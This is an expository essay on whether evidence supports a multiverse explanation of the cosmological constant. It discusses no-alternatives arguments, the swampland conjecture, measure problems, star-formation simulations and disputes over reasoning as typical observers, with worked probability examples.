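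In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed as a rule of confirmation that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for whatever follows from it. Rudolf Carnap rejected the rule a few years later because it fails when confirmation means a rise in probability. But as Glymour notes, a theory can never be more probable than its consequences. In the example, anyone who gives $T$ a credence of 0.33 must give a multiverse at least that much, even though the multiverse has just become less credible.

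Carroll makes the safer claim that anyone with substantial credences in both inflation and string theory would naturally have a substantial credence in a multiverse. Inflation is *eternal* in many models, which means that it stops in some regions but always continues elsewhere, so it keeps producing new regions. String theory could give those regions different constants. The argument is reasonable, but it requires both theories to be true together. Someone who gives inflation 80 per cent and string theory 60 per cent must give at least 40 per cent to both being true, but for someone who gives them 60 and 30 per cent, the minimum is zero.

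Alonso-Serrano and Jannes report that only very specific versions of string theory seem to allow inflation, and that physicists are just beginning to understand the details. Even if the two theories are compatible, inflation must also be eternal and string theory must have the right states.

Evidence for inflation need not be evidence for a multiverse either. If new measurements of the microwave background strongly favoured a model in which inflation ended everywhere, they would raise the credence in inflation as a whole but lower the credence in eternal inflation. A measurement that all models of inflation predict equally well would raise both credences in the same proportion.

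### When nobody can find an alternative

Polchinski defends string theory partly by arguing that physicists have very few ways to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. Gravity becomes uncontrollably strong at short distances in a simple quantum version of Einstein's theory, and most attempts to soften it conflict with relativity. The philosopher Richard Dawid has examined whether a failure to find alternatives to a theory is evidence for it, and in 2015 he, Hartmann and Sprenger published a proof that it can be.

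Their *no-alternatives argument* depends on how many acceptable alternatives to a theory exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. If there are few, the theory is more likely to be right, and scientists who search for alternatives are more likely to find none. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that there are few alternatives, which makes the theory more probable. The proof assumes that the search affects the theory's probability only through the number of alternatives, and that we are not already certain of that number.

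How much the theory's probability rises depends on how good scientists are at finding alternatives. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that few alternatives exist. The theory has a 50 per cent chance of being true if there are few and a 1 per cent chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 5.9 per cent. Suppose also that scientists are certain to find none if there are few.

| Chance of finding nothing if there are many alternatives | Credence in the theory after a failed search |
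|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 6% |

Dawid accepts this limit in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017). He says that if someone suspects scientists have not been diligent or clever enough, a failed search mainly confirms that suspicion and hardly supports the theory.

He therefore adds two other arguments. The *meta-inductive argument* is that if earlier theories from the same research tradition also lacked alternatives and later passed experimental tests, there is a reason to trust the new one. The argument from *unexpected explanatory coherence* applies when a theory made to explain one thing turns out to explain another. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) stresses that the support is significant only if at least two of the three arguments apply.

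In their 2014 *Nature* article defending testability, George Ellis and Joe Silk objected that Dawid was changing the standard by which science judges theories. They argued that conclusions derived from mathematics need not hold in the real world, and that experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including the Georgi–Glashow model (SU(5)), which failed its test of proton decay.

The failure of SU(5) doesn't refute the meta-inductive argument, which claims only to raise a probability, but it belongs in the record on which that argument relies. So do two failures that Alonso-Serrano and Jannes mention: the theory that atoms are vortices, which many British physicists defended for decades in the nineteenth century, and Arthur Eddington's attempt to derive the constants of physics from pure thought. Polchinski's list of successes includes the W, Z and Higgs particles, most of whose properties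 theorists predicted before experiments found them. He concedes, though, that those predictions crossed much smaller gaps than the one between present experiments and the Planck scale. Their success is therefore weak evidence that theorists can cross the larger gap.

The argument's premise is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) notes that cautious scientists rarely say a theory has no alternatives, and usually say it is the best available. Even SU(5) was only the most appealing theory available. The paper also calls Dawid's application of his criteria to string theory extremely generous.

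The same reasoning applies to the cosmological constant, because physicists have searched for decades for a mechanism that makes it small. Suppose someone assigns a 50 per cent probability each to a mechanism and a multiverse. If physicists would have had a 30 per cent chance of finding the mechanism by now, their failure lowers its probability from 50 to 41 per cent. If the chance was 90 per cent, the probability falls to 9 per cent. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures, since a mechanism might depend on a theory of quantum gravity that is still incomplete.

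### A conjecture against positive vacuum energy

If a calculation can raise the credence in a multiverse, a different result must be able to lower it. In June 2018 Georges Obied, Hirosi Ooguri, Lev Spodyneiko and Cumrun Vafa conjectured that string theory does not allow states with a constant positive vacuum energy. Let $V$ be the energy density of empty space, which depends on the size and shape of the extra dimensions. In Planck units, the conjecture is

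$$|\nabla V| \ge c\,V$$

where $\nabla V$ is the slope of the energy and $c$ is a positive number of order 1. A state can stay as it is only where the slope is zero, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. According to the conjecture, the slope can't be zero where $V$ is positive, so there are no valleys above zero energy. This would rule out even the long-lived but temporary states proposed in 2003.

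Alonso-Serrano and Jannes describe the wider programme to which the conjecture belongs. Its supporters hold that many theories that look acceptable at low energies are inconsistent with quantum gravity, and call these the *swampland*. There might be far fewer than $10^{500}$ consistent states, perhaps only one, which would leave little room for a string multiverse.

Frederik Denef, Arthur Hebecker and Timm Wrase soon raised a problem for the first version of the conjecture. The energy of the Higgs field has a hilltop, where the slope is zero and the energy is positive. A revised version from later in 2018 allows hilltops if the energy curves downwards steeply enough, but still forbids valleys. If this version is right, dark energy has to come from a field that is still changing, so measurements of whether dark energy varies over time are relevant to the conjecture.

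The case for the conjecture resembles a no-alternatives argument. Supporters note that nobody has constructed a state with positive vacuum energy that all experts accept, and that the inequality appears to hold in extreme limits where string theory calculations are easiest. Opponents reply that realistic states lie away from those limits and are difficult to calculate, so we should expect no undisputed examples even if many such states exist. As with the search for a mechanism, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed if such states exist.

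In 2024 Liam McAllister and colleagues published explicit candidates for the kind of state proposed in 2003. They chose particular shapes and fluxes for the extra dimensions and computed the leading contributions to the energy. They could not yet calculate all the smaller corrections, which might remove the valleys. In 2025 the conjecture was still unproved, and physicists disagreed about whether a complete calculation would confirm any of the proposed states.

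A physicist can change her credences without waiting for a proof. The physicist who became convinced that string theory had enough states reached a credence of 59 per cent in the theory. If the conjecture now makes her only 50 per cent sure that it has enough states, her credence in string theory falls to about 44 per cent, the average of 59 per cent with the states and 30 per cent without. Her credence that string theory is true and explains the constant through its many states falls by half, from 59 per cent to 29.

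## 2004 to 2024: recalculating how likely the observed value is

If the string landscape has enough states, some regions will have a constant as small as ours, but few observers may live in them. The measured value supports the multiverse only if observers in a multiverse would be reasonably likely to find it. The 1997 calculation put the chance of a constant as small as ours at roughly 5 to 20 per cent, but it let only the constant vary and used the matter in galaxies as a stand-in for observers. It also did not address how to count observers in an infinite multiverse. Later calculations dropped these simplifications, and their results range from 0.5 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

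### Larger ripples tolerate a larger constant

The density ripples from which galaxies grew might also differ in strength from region to region. Weinberg's limit on the constant grows as the cube of the ripples' strength, because stronger ripples collapse earlier, when matter is denser. If the ripples are twice as strong, galaxies can form with a constant eight times as large. *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse* (Bousso and Leichenauer 2009) derives this by comparing two times. If $Q$ is the strength of the ripples, structures form at a time proportional to $Q^{-3/2}$, and vacuum energy takes over at a time proportional to $\Lambda^{-1/2}$. Whether structures form before vacuum energy takes over therefore depends only on $Q^3/\Lambda$.

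With the 1997 method and a smoothing length of 2 megaparsecs, about 12 per cent of observers find a constant as small as ours if their ripples are as large as ours. The figure drops to about 2 per cent if the ripples are twice as large and to about 0.02 per cent if they are ten times as large. Regions with larger ripples also contain more observers, because observers can exist there with a wider range of values of the constant. If half of all regions had ripples like ours and half had ripples twice as large, eight in nine observers would live in regions with the larger ripples, and about 3 per cent of all observers would find a constant as small as ours.

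In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin complains that a reasonable change to the set of universes in which we assume we are typical can turn a true conclusion into a false one. Letting the ripples vary is such a change. How much it weakens the argument depends on how common larger ripples are, which nobody knows, and on whether they make life impossible in other ways. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) places our ripples in the middle of the range that allows observers, so observers could also exist where the ripples are larger.

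A defender can reply that we have measured the ripples and may hold them fixed. Bousso and Leichenauer consider this a legitimate first test, after which each additional quantity gives the theory another chance to fail. The rules of probability show what the reply leaves out. For a multiverse theory $M$,

$$P(\Lambda, Q \mid M) = P(Q \mid M) \times P(\Lambda \mid Q, M)$$

In the example, the second factor is the earlier 12 per cent, but the first is only 1 in 9. Ignoring the first factor is fair only if the rival theory predicts the ripples no better than the multiverse does.

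### Counting observers in an infinite multiverse

Eternal inflation produces infinitely many regions, and each may be infinitely large. The fraction of observers who see a given value of the constant is then infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. The same problem arises with the whole numbers. Half of them are even if we count in the usual order. If we instead count two odd numbers for each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), every number still appears exactly once, but the share of even numbers approaches a third. To get a definite fraction of observers, physicists need a rule for cutting off the count, called a *measure*, and the problem of finding the right one is called the *measure problem*.

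One obvious rule is to count every observer who lives before a certain time and then let that time go to infinity. But an inflating multiverse grows so fast that most of its volume is always new, so the result depends on how the rule defines time. De Simone and colleagues calculate that, with ordinary clock time, civilisations that evolved a billion years faster than ours would have about $\exp(10^{60})$ times as much space available. Almost all observers should then measure a microwave background temperature of 2.9 kelvin or higher, whereas we measure 2.73. This mismatch is a good reason to reject the rule, independent of the cosmological constant.

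The *scale-factor cut-off* measures time by how much space has expanded, which shrinks the advantage of evolving a billion years faster to about 20 per cent. A large positive constant makes a region expand exponentially from an early date, so the region reaches the cut-off before many observers can evolve. De Simone and colleagues find that this makes observing a constant more than about ten times ours much less likely. They assume a flat prior, count clumps of matter at least as heavy as the one around the Milky Way, and allow five billion years for observers to appear.

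The *causal patch* rule counts only observers inside the region that can affect a single path through spacetime. The idea comes from black hole physics, where describing the inside and the outside together seems to duplicate information. A positive cosmological constant creates a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. A larger constant brings the horizon closer, so the patch contains less matter and fewer observers. A variant, the *causal diamond*, also excludes places that light from the start of the path has not yet reached.

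The scale-factor cut-off and the causal patch favour similar positive values, but they disagree once negative values are allowed. Under the scale-factor cut-off, our constant lies within two standard deviations of the average if life can continue until a collapsing universe ends, and within one if life stops when the collapse begins. Bousso and Leichenauer apply the causal patch, let only the constant vary, and assume that observers appear 10 billion years after stars form. They find that 99.7 per cent of observers see a smaller value than ours, and most see a negative one. If space is curved enough, the causal patch predicts a negative constant of the smallest size available in the landscape. Bousso and Leichenauer suggest that the causal patch might apply only to regions with a positive constant, or that the landscape might contain no values much smaller than ours.

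De Simone and colleagues propose choosing among measures by comparing their predictions with observations. Barnes, Elahi and colleagues object in *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018) that a suitably contrived measure can make any value of the constant practically certain. If a measure is chosen because it fits the observations, the fit does not count as a success.

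Each side is partly right. A physicist can treat the measure like any other adjustable parameter and use the data to learn which measure is more credible. But if she gave the successful measure a prior probability of only 10 per cent, it contributes a tenth of its likelihood to the likelihood of the multiverse.

### Landscapes that favour a negative constant

Ellis and Smolin (2009), in *The weak anthropic principle and the landscape of string theory*, found a prediction that hardly depends on the measure. String theorists had estimated that a finite number of habitable states, perhaps $10^{500}$, have a positive constant. Other work suggested that infinitely many states have a negative one. If infinitely many of these negative states are also habitable, and no state is given infinitely more weight than another, a randomly chosen observer has zero probability of finding a positive constant.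 The observed positive value would then rule out either the landscape or the anthropic argument.

The authors warned that nobody knew whether the set would still be infinite if it included only habitable states. The assumption about weights is also doubtful. If inflation produces each successive state in the list half as often as the one before, the total weight of the infinitely many states is finite, and the conclusion no longer follows.

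The worry about the sign has still persisted. *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) notes that the constant is negative or zero in all the well-established models of string theory. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (2026) accepts a negative constant and adds an axion field, so that every universe in the model eventually collapses.

### Simulated universes

Matter in a galaxy produces no observers unless some of it becomes stars. Barnes and colleagues therefore used EAGLE, a computer simulation of galaxy formation that tracks dark matter and gas and approximates cooling, star formation, exploding stars and black holes. They varied the cosmological constant from zero to 300 times the observed value and kept the early universe the same in each run.

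Star formation turned out to be much less sensitive to the constant than the anthropic argument requires. In our universe, it peaked about 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, while the expansion began to accelerate only at 7.6 billion years. A constant ten times as large therefore makes little difference. The total number of stars drops significantly only when the constant exceeds about 30 times its observed value, partly because gas that exploding stars and black holes blow out of a galaxy no longer falls back in. After 20 billion years, about 4 per cent of the ordinary matter has become stars in a universe without a constant, compared with 0.5 per cent in one where the constant is 100 times ours.

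When Barnes and colleagues gave every piece of matter an equal chance of being in a region with any given constant, the median observer saw 59 times our value. Giving more weight to stars with the heavy elements that planets need lowered this to 45. Only about 2 per cent of observers saw a constant as small as ours. With the causal patch, 86 to 93 per cent did, but nearly all of this agreement came from the shrinking patch rather than from the constant's effect on stars. When the team repeated the calculation using the star formation of a universe with no constant, so that the constant could not affect the stars, one median moved only from 0.34 to 0.37 times our value.

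Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, used equations instead of a simulation, which let them follow star formation into the indefinite future for constants up to 100,000 times ours. In their model, our universe eventually turns 23 per cent of its ordinary matter into stars, close to the maximum of 27 per cent, which occurs at about a tenth of our constant. The fraction falls below 5 per cent only above 100 times our constant. Our constant is still not typical, because there are so many more large values than small ones. With a flat prior, the median observer sees a constant 539 times ours, and only 0.5 per cent of observers see one as small as ours.

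Sorini and colleagues compare their result with two others, by Sudoh and colleagues in 2017 and Oh and colleagues in 2022.

| Calculation | Median constant (ours = 1) | Observers who see a constant as small as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoh and colleagues | 9 to 12 | 7 to 10% |
| Barnes and colleagues, equal weight for all matter | 45 to 59 | 1.9 to 2.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues, causal diamond | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73 to 90% |
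| Barnes and colleagues, causal patch | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86 to 93% |
| Oh and colleagues | 8 | 13% |
| Sorini and colleagues | 539 | 0.5% |

Sudoh's team counted only stars that exist after 15 billion years, and Sorini and colleagues find that most stars form much later when the constant is large. Timing explains only part of the difference in results, because stopping the Sorini calculation at 20.7 billion years, when the EAGLE runs end, raises its figure only to 0.7 per cent. Sorini and colleagues also acknowledge that their model has no separate treatment of black holes. Black holes might reduce star formation most in universes with a large constant and so make our value less unusual. But Oh's simulations also had no separate treatment of black holes, and they gave 13 per cent. The whole range from 0.5 to 13 per cent seems best treated as uncertainty about how stars form in universes nobody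 can observe.

The choice of what to count in place of observers can also reverse the conclusion, as it did for the masses of neutrinos, very light particles that slow the growth of small structures. In *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* (2015), Bousso, Mainemer Katz and Zukowski find that the small masses we observe look very untypical if we count clumps of dark matter, but fit if we count galaxies. This is because, they argue, gas would cool too slowly to form stars if the masses were much larger. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) lets many constants vary and multiplies the protons per universe by the stars per proton and the observers per star. It describes the number of observers per star as highly sensitive to assumptions about what life needs.

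The two papers of 2026 try to avoid such counting. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* considers only whether intelligent life is possible in a given environment, and *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* treats only qualitative requirements as convincing, such as the need for at least one galaxy. This removes a lot of guesswork, but it doesn't make the observed value more typical. With a flat prior, the chance of a value as small as ours goes back to the 0.4 per cent implied by Weinberg's limit of 1987.

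### What a different prior would do

Schwartz-Perlov and Vilenkin tested the flat prior on the model with many fluxes in *Probabilities in the Bousso-Polchinski multiverse* and found a jagged distribution instead. How often a state occurs depends on how easily bubbles of it form, which can differ enormously between states with almost the same cosmological constant. The distribution might still be flat on average if the habitable range contains a huge number of states. The shape matters because a prior proportional to the constant would exclude our value at 99.9 per cent confidence.

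Other priors make the observed value more likely in a multiverse. Sorini and colleagues consider one that is flat in the vacuum's energy scale instead of its density, which raises the chance of a value as small as ours from 0.5 to 39 per cent. They do not adopt it, because they know of no compelling reason for it and because it excludes negative values of the constant. Barnes and colleagues rule out a logarithmic prior using the 1997 argument that zero is not a special value.

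Changing the prior to spread credence evenly over the energy scale makes a value as small as ours about 75 times as probable in a multiverse, but it makes a small value more than 10^40 times as probable without one. Using this prior to defend the multiverse against Sorini's result therefore removes most of the multiverse's advantage over chance.

### From a tail probability to a likelihood

The 0.5 per cent is a *tail probability*, the chance of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. Bousso and colleagues describe the usual test, which rejects a model if the observed value lies too many standard deviations from the predicted average. A tail of 0.5 per cent corresponds to about 2.6 standard deviations. Sorini and colleagues conclude that their result in principle rules out the simplest multiverse, subject to the assumptions of their model.

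Bayes' rule uses a likelihood instead, which we can estimate from the tail. In Sorini's model, the values between zero and ours are about equally likely and have a total probability of 0.5 per cent. Astronomers know the constant to within about 1 per cent either way, which gives a window 2 per cent as wide as that interval. The likelihood is therefore about $0.02 \times 0.005 = 10^{-4}$.

If the constant's value is due to chance, we can use a flat prior over the range that low-energy supersymmetry allows, from $-10^{-64}$ to $10^{-64}$ in Planck units. The measured density is $1.2 \times 10^{-123}$. The probability of a positive constant no larger than the measured value is then about $6 \times 10^{-60}$, and that of a value inside the 2 per cent window is about $10^{-61}$.

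| Hypothesis | Probability of the measured value, to within 1% |
|---|---|
| Multiverse, star formation from Oh and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Multiverse, star formation from Barnes and colleagues, all matter weighted equally | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Multiverse, star formation from Sorini and colleagues | $10^{-4}$ |
| Chance, in a single universe | $10^{-61}$ |

Even the least successful of these multiverse calculations makes the observed value $10^{57}$ times as probable as chance does. A physicist who initially thought the multiverse a trillion times less credible than chance would therefore still favour it by $10^{45}$ to 1. These odds apply only if the large contributions to the vacuum energy are real. If they are not, the multiverse has to be compared with the catch-all instead.

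The low tail probability matters more when we compare one multiverse theory with another. The causal patch gives our value a likelihood of up to about 1 per cent, 100 times the likelihood in Sorini's calculation with a flat prior. But a high tail probability can also count against a theory. In the causal-patch calculation with negative constants, 99.7 per cent of observers see a value below ours, which makes our value improbably large.

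### Against a theory nobody has proposed

An unknown theory could make the measured value as probable as Sorini's version of the multiverse does, without predicting the constant at all accurately. For example, a theory might guarantee a small positive constant, with equal credence for each of the 80 powers of ten from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-120}$ in Planck units. The probability of the measured value, to within 1 per cent, would again be about $10^{-4}$. The likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so the measurement would favour neither theory.

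The next table shows the outcome for a physicist who begins with equal credence in the multiverse and in an unknown theory. "Small" means the constant falls within the range in the second column.

| Probability that the unknown theory makes the constant small | Range of small values, with equal credence for each power of ten | Credence in the multiverse, using Sorini | Credence in the multiverse, using Oh |
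|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | a tenth to ten times today's matter density | 2% | 36% |
| 100% | $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-120}$ | about 50% | 96% |
| 1% | $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-120}$ | 99% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The disagreement about star formation also matters here, although it made no practical difference in the comparison with chance. In the middle row, the result is either even odds or near certainty, depending on which view of star formation is right.

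Allowing for negative constants could lower the multiverse's share further, because all the likelihoods from star formation assume a positive constant. When Bousso and Leichenauer let the ripples vary and used the causal diamond, negative constants were 12 to 25 times as probable as positive ones. If a similar ratio applied to Sorini's calculation, and the unknown theory were equally likely to produce either sign, the credence in the multiverse would fall from about 50 per cent to between 7 and 12 per cent.

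## 2000 to 2026: the dispute over reasoning as typical observers

The number of observers in a multiverse who would find a constant like ours determines what we should expect only if we may reason as though we had been drawn at random from all its observers. No such draw took place, and critics reject this step for several reasons. Their objections affect different parts of the argument.

### What galaxies already imply

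In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Smolin defends his claim that the 1987 limit follows from the existence of galaxies alone. If astronomers had found a constant 1,000 times the critical density, he argues, physicists would have asked how galaxies had formed here anyway, perhaps from stronger ripples in the early universe, rather than rejecting the multiverse. The deduction therefore did not depend on the multiverse, and Smolin says a robot or a disembodied spirit could have made it. Koberinski and colleagues likewise regard Weinberg's result as a plausible constraint, not a prediction.

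This objection shows that the limit is not evidence for a multiverse, but it does not apply to the claim about typical values. The estimate that 5 to 20 per cent of observers find a constant as small as ours comes from weighting each universe by its number of observers, and we can't infer that weighting from the galaxies around us.

Smolin separately objects that the claim about typical values is sensitive to the strength of the ripples. He cites a calculation by Michael Graesser and colleagues in which letting the strength vary lowers the probability from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10,000. He also objects that the assumption that we are typical often fails where we can check it. For example, he does not live in the world's most populous city or country. This second objection is weak, because most people don't live in the most populous city either, so living elsewhere is typical.

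Treating the existence of galaxies as background knowledge makes a small constant certain under every hypothesis, so the constant's smallness is also no longer evidence against chance. The philosopher Elliott Sober still defends this treatment of fine-tuning, arguing that nobody can observe their own non-existence.

Palonen (2009), in *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning*, answers with the example of a blindfolded prisoner who has just survived a firing squad. He knows that the squad had either two marksmen or a thousand. If each marksman misses one time in ten, the prisoner's chance of surviving was 1 in 100 with the small squad and 1 in $10^{1000}$ with the large one. He should conclude that he faced the small squad, even though he could not have observed his own death. Our existence is likewise part of the evidence, and it counts against chance as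 an explanation because chance made it improbable.

### The dice and this universe

Palonen also thinks that a multiverse does not make the cosmological constant we observe any more probable. The philosopher Ian Hacking made the basic argument in 1987. Someone walks into a room, sees a pair of dice land on a double six, and concludes that the dice have probably been rolling all evening. Hacking called this the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. The roll had a 1 in 36 chance of a double six whether it was the first or the hundredth, so the likelihood ratio between many earlier rolls and none is 1.

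The conclusion would be reasonable if the visitor had waited outside until someone called her in to see a double six. With one roll, the chance of a call is still 1/36, or 2.8 per cent. With a hundred rolls it is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{35}{36}\right)^{100} \approx 0.94$$

The call therefore favours a hundred rolls by about 34 to 1, and would raise a credence of 50 per cent to 97 per cent. The difference is that she would have been called into the room after any double six.

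In 2000 Roger White applied this to the multiverse. He argued that our evidence is that *this* universe allows life, and other universes have no effect on the constants of this one. The weaker statement that *some* universe allows life would favour a multiverse, but we should not substitute it for the stronger one, because that discards information. White allows an exception when we would have learned of every success, as with the visitor outside the door. Palonen compares a fisherman, who sees every fish in his net, with a fish that can see only itself, and concludes that we are like the fish.

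If he is right, a multiverse explains the small constant no better than chance does. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush objected that nobody reasons this way about planets, since we accept the large number of planets as an explanation of why the Earth is suitable for life. Palonen replies that other planets are part of our data because we can see them, but we can't see other universes.

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, examine general rules for *self-locating evidence*, which is evidence about who, where or when one is. They find that, under all the leading rules, fine-tuned life in our own universe is evidence for a multiverse, at least in an idealised setting. They also prove two theorems showing that the same holds under any rule that meets a few reasonable conditions.

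A small example shows how rules that disagree with one another can agree on this. Let each universe have a 1 in 1,000 chance of allowing observers, and compare one universe with a thousand:

| What counts as the evidence | One universe | A thousand universes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This universe, fixed in advance, allows observers | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| At least one universe allows observers | 0.001 | 0.63 | 630 |
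| The expected number of universes with observers | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 |

Only the first row supports Hacking and White, and it assumes that our universe would have existed on either hypothesis and could have turned out lifeless. That kind of assumption fits the dice case, since the visitor exists whatever the dice show, but it fits eternal inflation badly. If a region had formed with an enormous constant, it is hard to see in what sense it would have been our universe rather than another one, and we certainly did not exist beforehand to observe the outcome. The this-universe objection therefore seems to fail, although that conclusion depends on a question about the identity of universes that physics does not answer.

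### Humans and Jovians

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to treating us as a random draw. They imagine two theories of how life develops, one predicting a vast population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and the other predicting none. If we were a random draw from the solar system's intelligent beings, being human would be strong evidence that these Jovians do not exist. In Carroll's version, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the two theories start out equally credible and Jovians, if they exist, make up over 99 per cent of the population. Being human then lowers the probability that they exist to below 1 per cent, without any observation of Jupiter.

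Hartle and Srednicki think that if there are $H$ humans and $J$ Jovians, it is a mistake to multiply the likelihood by $H/(H+J)$. They call this the *selection fallacy*, because no process selected us. They also point out that both of them are human. If being human were the result of a random draw for each of them, they would have to apply the factor twice, which is wrong because whether one of them is human is not independent of whether the other is.

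They propose to use only the fact that someone, somewhere, has exactly our data. Their model is a universe that passes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Observers exist in any one cycle with probability $p$, and we see red. If a theory has $N_R$ red cycles, the likelihood is the chance that at least one of them contains observers:

$$P(\text{red} \mid T) = 1-(1-p)^{N_R}$$

The next table compares a theory in which all of 1,000 cycles are red with one in which only 10 are.

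| Chance of observers in each cycle | Ratio for "all red", using only "someone sees red" | Ratio for "all red", if we are a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1.001 | 100 |

When observers are rare, the two methods nearly agree. When observers are common, seeing red is almost no evidence for one theory over the other under Hartle and Srednicki's method, because both theories make it practically certain that somebody sees red. Hartle and Srednicki accept this result and note that it matters for inflation, which can produce many instances of any situation we can conceive of.

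In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how anyone could test a theory under which every possible human observation happens somewhere. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) illustrate the problem with two urns in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*. The first urn holds 2 white balls and 8 black, and the second holds 8 white and 2 black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the first urn is 1/5. If she may use only the fact that the urn contains at least one white ball, the probability stays at 1/2, because that is true of both urns.

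Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, objects on more technical grounds. He agrees with Hartle and Srednicki that a theory can make us untypical and still be true, since a high prior can outweigh a low likelihood. But he requires a theory's likelihoods for all the possible data to add up to 1, so that a theory that allows several outcomes has to divide its probability among them, as every theory with an adjustable number does. In a universe with many cycles of both colours, "someone sees red" and "someone sees blue" each have a probability close to 1, so they add up to almost 2.

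Srednicki and Hartle later proposed that physicists test a theory together with a separate assumption about which observer we are among those with our data. That restores definite likelihoods, but Azhar and colleagues object that a suitable assumption can make almost any theory fit the data. In a large enough universe, somebody with our history measures a microwave background of 5 kelvin, so a theorist could predict 5 kelvin just by assuming that we are that person.

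### Typical of what?

Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, defend treating ourselves as randomly drawn observers as a way of being right as often as possible. Vilenkin illustrates this with a conference where 80 per cent of the guests wear white hats and the rest wear black. Guests cannot see their own hats and must each bet on the colour of theirs. If they all bet on white, 80 per cent win, even if the hats were not handed out at random. After 20 such conferences, 99.7 per cent of the guests would have won more bets than they lost.

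The guests know which population to count, and the Jovian example shows how we can reason badly when we don't know. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore say that the ideal *reference class*, the group in which an observer treats herself as typical, contains only observers with exactly the same information. Azhar and colleagues adopt nearly the same rule, based on everything an observer believes about herself and her surroundings. No Jovian shares our beliefs, so our reference class excludes Jovians, and being human is no longer evidence about Jupiter.

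Garriga and Vilenkin's second reply applies to someone who starts by knowing only that he is an intelligent being in the solar system. It requires the *self-indication assumption*, the controversial rule that our existence favours theories with more observers. Under that rule, he should first favour the theory that Jovians exist by a factor of $(H+J)/H$. Discovering that he is human then counts against that theory by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

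The narrow class avoids absurd conclusions, but within it the measured value of the cosmological constant is certain and can't test a theory, because everyone who shares our present information has already measured the same value. Garriga and Vilenkin solve this by separating prediction from explanation. An astronomer in the mid-1990s knew only that the constant was less than about four times today's matter density. For observers in her position, a multiverse made all positive values below that limit roughly equally likely. She could therefore have predicted with 95 per cent confidence that the constant would exceed 0.2 times the matter density, as the measured value does.

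To explain why the constant is small, they widen the class to human-like observers in regions where only the constant differs. This favors the multiverse over chance by at least $10^{60}$ to 1. But widening the class requires choosing what to leave out of our information and whom to count as human-like, and the narrow class was meant to avoid such choices.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal took the opposite course, proposing that we use everything we know, down to the smallest memory, and dispense with reference classes. The likelihood of a theory is then the probability that someone with exactly our memories exists. Since any given set of memories is extremely improbable, this probability grows in proportion to the number of observers in situations like ours, as in the first row of the red-and-blue table.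 Garriga and Vilenkin point out that Neal assumes a universe small enough for such detailed information to single out one observer. In an infinite multiverse, someone with our memories certainly exists, so the rule loses its power to discriminate, as Hartle and Srednicki's does.

### Counting observations instead of observers

In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ* (2006), Starkman and Trotta showed how much anthropic predictions of Λ depend on what physicists count. They kept the usual assumptions, including a flat prior and only positive values of Λ, but weighted each universe by the maximum number of observations its inhabitants could ever make.

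Observations require energy, and the horizon that a positive cosmological constant creates limits how much energy an observer can collect. A positive constant also keeps empty space slightly above absolute zero, which sets a minimum energy for each observation. With a smaller constant, an observer can collect more energy and needs less for each observation. For constants far smaller than ours, the number of possible observations is inversely proportional to the constant.

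This has the same effect as the logarithmic prior that Martel and colleagues rejected, since each power of ten gets about the same weight. Starkman and Trotta end the range at $10^{-500}$ in Planck units, roughly the smallest value they would expect in the string landscape, so nearly all observations are made where the constant is far too small to detect. The probability of observing a constant at least as large as ours is $9 \times 10^{-6}$ if intelligent observers arise when the universe reaches the present age of ours. It is $5 \times 10^{-4}$ if they arise at a tenth of that age, and $4 \times 10^{-12}$ if they arise at ten times that age.

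They claim only that counting observations is no worse than counting galaxies. *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* (2008) reaches an even more extreme result by counting observers at every epoch. Almost all the weight goes to a constant of exactly zero, because a universe with a positive constant eventually stops producing observers.

The weakness of both schemes is that they include observers in the remote future. We know that our universe is about 14 billion years old, so anyone who uses that information should leave out observations made trillions of years from now. The schemes' numbers are a good reason to choose a class of observers carefully, but they don't show that every choice is equally good. Leaving out the remote future still doesn't settle whether to count galaxies, stars or planets.

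### Ignorance and flat distributions

In 2010, the philosopher John Norton objected more generally that ignorance of something does not entitle us to spread probability over it evenly. In *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, Dàvila (2026) applies this objection to the number of observers. If we know nothing about that number, we have no more reason to believe "one or two" than "one". But probabilities add, so "one or two" must be more probable than "one" unless the probability of "two" is zero. No probability distribution can describe complete ignorance, and anyone who adopts one adds information without acknowledging it.

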